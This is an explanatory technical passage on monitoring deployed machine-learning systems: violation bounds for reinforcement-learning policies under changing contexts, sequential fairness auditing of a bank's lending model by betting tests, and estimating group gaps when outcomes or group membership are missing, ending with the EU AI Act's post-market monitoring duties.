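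The method first trains a policy in the ordinary way, records 1,000 of its trajectories and labels each one safe or unsafe. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a few numbers and can also generate new states, learns from the states the policy encountered. The method then fits two linear boundaries, known as barrier certificates, in this compressed space. The inner boundary encloses states that seem safe under a strict standard, and the outer one uses a looser standard. Training then continues from starting points that tend to lead into the region between the two boundaries.

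The table gives the resulting lower and upper bounds on the probability that a trajectory is unsafe, with a stated error probability of 0.001. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole is a pole balanced on a moving cart. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

| Second phase of training | Ant: bounds | Ant: reward | CartPole: bounds | CartPole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11–0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21–0.48 | 0.80 |
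| Generated scenarios | 0.09–0.18 | 0.94 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.96 |
| More ordinary training | 0.20–0.45 | 0.81 | 0.21–0.43 | 0.91 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09–0.24 | 0.96 | 0.10–0.19 | 0.95 |
| CoDE, an environment generator | 0.08–0.29 | 0.93 | 0.15–0.29 | 0.97 |

Generated scenarios gave the narrowest bounds without a large loss of reward. If the bounds are right, the Ant policy clearly exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 and meets one of 0.20, but the bounds don't show whether it meets one of 0.10.

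There is reason to doubt the bounds, however. They rest on a theorem about *N* trajectories, *k* of them unsafe, and a boundary with *p* parameters. The violation probability is at most ε, with error probability δ, if

$$\binom{k+p-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+p-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\delta .$$

To calculate ε, the paper uses a simpler formula that it presents as a consequence of this theorem:

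$$\varepsilon = \frac1N\Big(k+p-1+\sqrt{2(k+p-1)\ln(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

With one parameter and no unsafe trajectories, the simpler formula gives a bound of zero however few trajectories there are, while the theorem gives 0.7% for 1,000 trajectories. With 11 parameters and 50 unsafe trajectories, the formula gives 8.9% and the theorem about 13.5%. The published upper bounds may therefore be too low, so a developer should use the theorem.

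The overall violation rate can also be checked more simply with an ordinary binomial interval, which doesn't need an autoencoder. If 130 of 1,000 fresh trajectories were unsafe, the interval at the same confidence would run from about 0.10 to 0.17. The generated scenarios are probably useful mainly for improving the policy. Both methods assume that the trajectories resemble those in deployment. This assumption fails whenever the environment changes, though Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial.

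### How violations grow with a change in context

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the effect of such a change. The context is a list of numbers that describes the current conditions, such as traffic density and the speed of other cars. If α is the violation probability in the old context and *d* is the distance between the old and new contexts, then

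$$\mathbb P(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \alpha + L\,d .$$

The constant *L* measures how sensitive safety is to the context. With α = 1%, *L* = 0.2 and a shift of 0.1, the violation probability is at most 3%.

The result assumes that the environment's transitions and the safety cost are both Lipschitz continuous in the context, meaning that they change at most in proportion to the change in context. The paper only sketches the proof, and *L* can be very large. For example, a vehicle travelling at 7 metres per second with 5 metres in which to stop can just do so at a friction coefficient of 0.50, but at 0.45 it needs 5.6 metres and crashes. This 0.05 drop in friction raises the violation probability from zero to one, so *L* must be at least 20.

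The constant also grows with the number of steps. If a new context alters each transition by 1% in total variation, the argument behind the simulation lemma bounds the increase in the probability of being in an unsafe state at 1 percentage point after one step and 63 percentage points after 100 steps. In practice, the developer measures *d* with a learned model of the context, so any change the model does not detect has a measured distance of zero.

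Tomashevskiy's method forecasts the context a short time ahead and compares the predicted shift with the shifts the agent recovered from in training. If the predicted shift is larger, the method applies a stricter safety threshold, and a shield replaces any action that fails it. In a simulated motorway merge, the full method reduced violations from 6.9% to 4.4% of steps in the first 1,000 steps after a change in traffic, averaged over ten runs. A version with only the shield reached 5.1%, and the confidence intervals overlap. From 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change, the shield-only version had fewer violations than the full method, 3.1% compared with 4.0%.

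These results support shielding, but they don't test the bound or show how quickly the agent recovers. The traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each window contained hundreds of changes. The paper also leaves out a full analysis of driving performance, so some of the improvement could come from excessive caution.

### Training for a set of environments

Instead of reacting to a change, the developer can train one policy to meet its limit in every environment in a set Φ:

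$$\max_\pi\; \text{average reward}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\phi\in\Phi}\,\text{cost}_\phi(\pi)\le\varepsilon .$$

This is stricter than domain randomization, which limits the average cost over the set. Training a policy this way is like training a classifier against reweighted populations, and the choice of set matters just as much.

Suppose the same vehicle must always be able to stop within 5 metres and can't measure friction. It has to drive slowly enough to stop within that distance on the most slippery floor in the set. The table shows what happens if the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.4.

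| Lowest friction in the training set | Highest safe speed | Result on the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.7 m/s | Needs 7.5 m to stop and crashes |
| 0.4 | 6.3 m/s | Stops just in time |
| 0.1 | 3.1 m/s | Stops in 1.25 m, but every trip takes twice as long as necessary |

If the set included a floor with almost no friction, the only permitted policy would be to stay still. The set should also exclude combinations of conditions that can't occur together, because the policy has to be cautious enough for the worst combination in the set.

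An adaptive policy can handle a wide set of friction values while losing less speed, since it slows down only when it detects a slippery floor. But it has to move on the floor before it can detect that the floor is slippery. A sensible approach is to start each episode at a speed that is safe for the whole set, then speed up as the evidence narrows the range of possible friction.

### Checking a gap repeatedly without false alarms

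If the bank recomputes the acceptance gap every week and raises an alarm whenever a statistical test finds a violation, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a test for any difference between two groups has a 5% false-alarm rate when used once. If the bank repeats it at equal intervals on the accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five checks, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty.

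Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, she sees one decision from each group and reinvests everything. Their simplest version tests whether the groups' rates are equal, and they extend it to allow a tolerance. For the bank's tolerance of 0.05, one suitable bet multiplies her wealth by

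$$1+\lambda\,(Y_A-Y_B-0.05),$$

where *Y* is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and λ is a stake that she chooses before seeing the decisions. With λ = 0.06, her wealth grows by 5.7% when the bank accepts only the applicant from group A, falls by 6.3% when it accepts only the one from group B, and falls by 0.3% when it treats them alike.

If group A's advantage is at most 0.05, the multiplier averages at most 1, so no choice of stakes gives her an expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. The bank can check her wealth after every pair of applicants and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, and the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%. To watch for an advantage in either direction, the bank can run two bets and raise each threshold to 40.

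### How many cases it takes to detect a gap of 0.08

Suppose group A's acceptance rate stays at 62% while group B's falls from 57% to 54%, so the gap moves from 0.05 to 0.08. For a single planned check with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the number needed from each group is

$$n = \frac{3.29^2\,(0.62\times0.38+0.54\times0.46)}{0.03^2} \approx 5{,}800 .$$

The next table compares this with the betting test, assuming the gambler uses the best fixed stake (about 0.06) and the gap is already 0.08 when monitoring begins.

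| Method | Applicants from each group | Time at 20,000 applications a year, equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| One planned check, 95% chance of detection | 5,800 | 7 months |
| Betting test, average time to alarm | 3,200 | 4 months |
| Betting test, 95% chance of detection | 8,400 | 10 months |

The betting test is usually faster than the planned check, but by chance it can take longer. If only a tenth of applicants come from group B, the planned check needs about 33,000 applications to include 3,300 from group B, which takes 20 months. A bank cannot count on either method to detect such a change within three months.

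Detection takes longer if the change comes after monitoring starts. While the gap is exactly 0.05, a gambler with this fixed stake loses wealth as fast as she later gains it, so each pair before the change adds about one pair to the delay. Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake as results come in, which should reduce the loss. The bank can also start a new bet each quarter and leave the old ones running. To keep the total false-alarm risk of four bets at 5%, it must raise each threshold from 20 to 80, and a new bet then needs about 4,700 pairs on average to detect the change.

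Some monitors report an interval for the gap instead of an alarm. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) distinguish pointwise intervals, which contain the true value at any one time with the stated probability, from uniform intervals, which contain it at all times at once with that probability. Only uniform intervals are safe for a bank that monitors continuously and acts on the results. In the paper's lending and college-admission examples, each update took less than a millisecond.

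Their method for systems with a partly hidden internal state assumes that the system has settled into a stable pattern, which a change in the population would break. Any estimate that uses the full history also changes slowly. If the gap is 0.05 for 10,000 pairs and 0.08 for the next 5,000, the overall estimate is only 0.06. A second estimate from the most recent cases would show the change sooner, but with a wider interval.

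An auditor may want to confirm compliance as well as detect violations. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) compares how well the data fit the best explanation with a fairness gap above the tolerance and the best explanation with a gap at or below it. The audit stops when one explanation fits much better than the other, or when the auditor runs out of queries. Audits of models with gaps near the tolerance often ended without a verdict. The stopping thresholds are practical choices without a proven error rate, so an auditor who needs a proven rate should use a betting test or a uniform interval instead.

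Access to the model's scores shortened some of these audits, but the gap between groups in average scores can differ from the gap in decisions. If everyone in one group scores 0.55, and half of the other group scores 0.90 and half 0.20, both groups average 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts all of the first group and half of the second.

Software for this kind of monitoring is becoming easier to use. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) expresses fairness requirements in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. *FairMon* (2026) adds a graphical interface for choosing data sources, editing the requirements and plotting the results over time. Plots make it easier to check the results repeatedly, so the bank still needs a threshold that accounts for repeated checks.

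The bank should also decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, such as by setting new decision thresholds or having people review rejected applications. If a change in the regional mix caused the alarm, the bank can use Shifty to test a replacement model for the new regional shares.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

To monitor equal opportunity, the bank has to wait for repayment outcomes, so the results for three-year loans describe applicants from three years ago. Missed payments in the first six months give an earlier signal, but they may predict default better in one group than in the other.

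The bank never observes outcomes for the applicants it rejects, however long it waits. If it counts only applicants with known outcomes, the true-positive rate is 100% in every group, because the bank accepted all of those applicants.

One solution is for the bank to accept a small random share of the applicants its model rejects. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants from group B would repay, and the model accepts 480 of them along with 80 who wouldn't. The bank then accepts one in 20 of the 440 rejected applicants, or 22 people, and counts each of them as 20 people. On average six of the 22 repay, which represents 120 rejected applicants who would have repaid, so the estimated true-positive rate is 480/(480 + 120) = 80%. The estimate is noisy, because four repayments would give 86% and eight would give 75%. Chugg and colleagues' method can handle data collected with known probabilities like these,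 even if the probabilities change over time. The bank has to weigh the value of this information against the harm that the extra defaults do to itself and the borrowers.

### When nobody records group membership

Many companies and agencies don't know the race of the people they make decisions about, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) shows how such estimates can give a range for the true gap between groups. The method also needs a small set of people whose race is known.

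Suppose the bank has equal numbers of applicants from two neighbourhoods. Group A makes up 80% of applicants in the first and 20% in the second. The bank knows these shares but not who belongs to which group. The true acceptance rates, which it can't see, are:

| | Group A | Group B | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood | 64% | 58% | 62.8% |
| Second neighbourhood | 58% | 52% | 53.2% |
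| Both | 62.8% | 53.2% | 58.0% |

The true gap is 0.096. The bank can calculate two estimates from the last column. The probabilistic estimate counts each applicant from the first neighbourhood as 80% A and 20% B, and each applicant from the second as 20% A and 80% B. This gives a gap of 0.058, which is too small because it ignores the difference between groups within a neighbourhood. The linear estimate divides the difference between neighbourhoods by the difference in their shares of group A, which gives 0.096/0.6 = 0.16. This is too large because it attributes the whole difference between neighbourhoods to group membership.

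Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between the two estimates when two conditions hold. Among people with the same estimated probability of belonging to A, members of A must have the higher acceptance rate on average. Within each actual group, acceptance must also tend to rise with that estimated probability. If both relationships are reversed, the estimates swap places as lower and upper bounds. If only one is reversed, the true gap can lie outside the range. The bank can check the conditions on the applicants whose group it knows, and here they hold. Even the lower estimate of 0.058 exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, so with enough data the bank could detect the violation without knowing anyone's group.

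On voting data, the method gave ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than earlier methods did. The result applies to very large samples, so the bank must widen the range at both ends to allow for sampling error. The estimated probabilities must also be correct for current applicants. If group A's share of applicants in the second neighbourhood rises to 40% and the bank still uses 20%, both estimates can be wrong. The bank should therefore regularly ask a new random sample of applicants about their group, though those who answer may differ from those who don't.

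### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set up and document a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the risks, and to follow a written monitoring plan. They must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to assess whether it still complies with the Act. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which would include the bank's model. It sets no numerical tolerance for a gap between groups and no false-alarm rate, so the provider has to choose and justify both. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their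 own EU safety rules.
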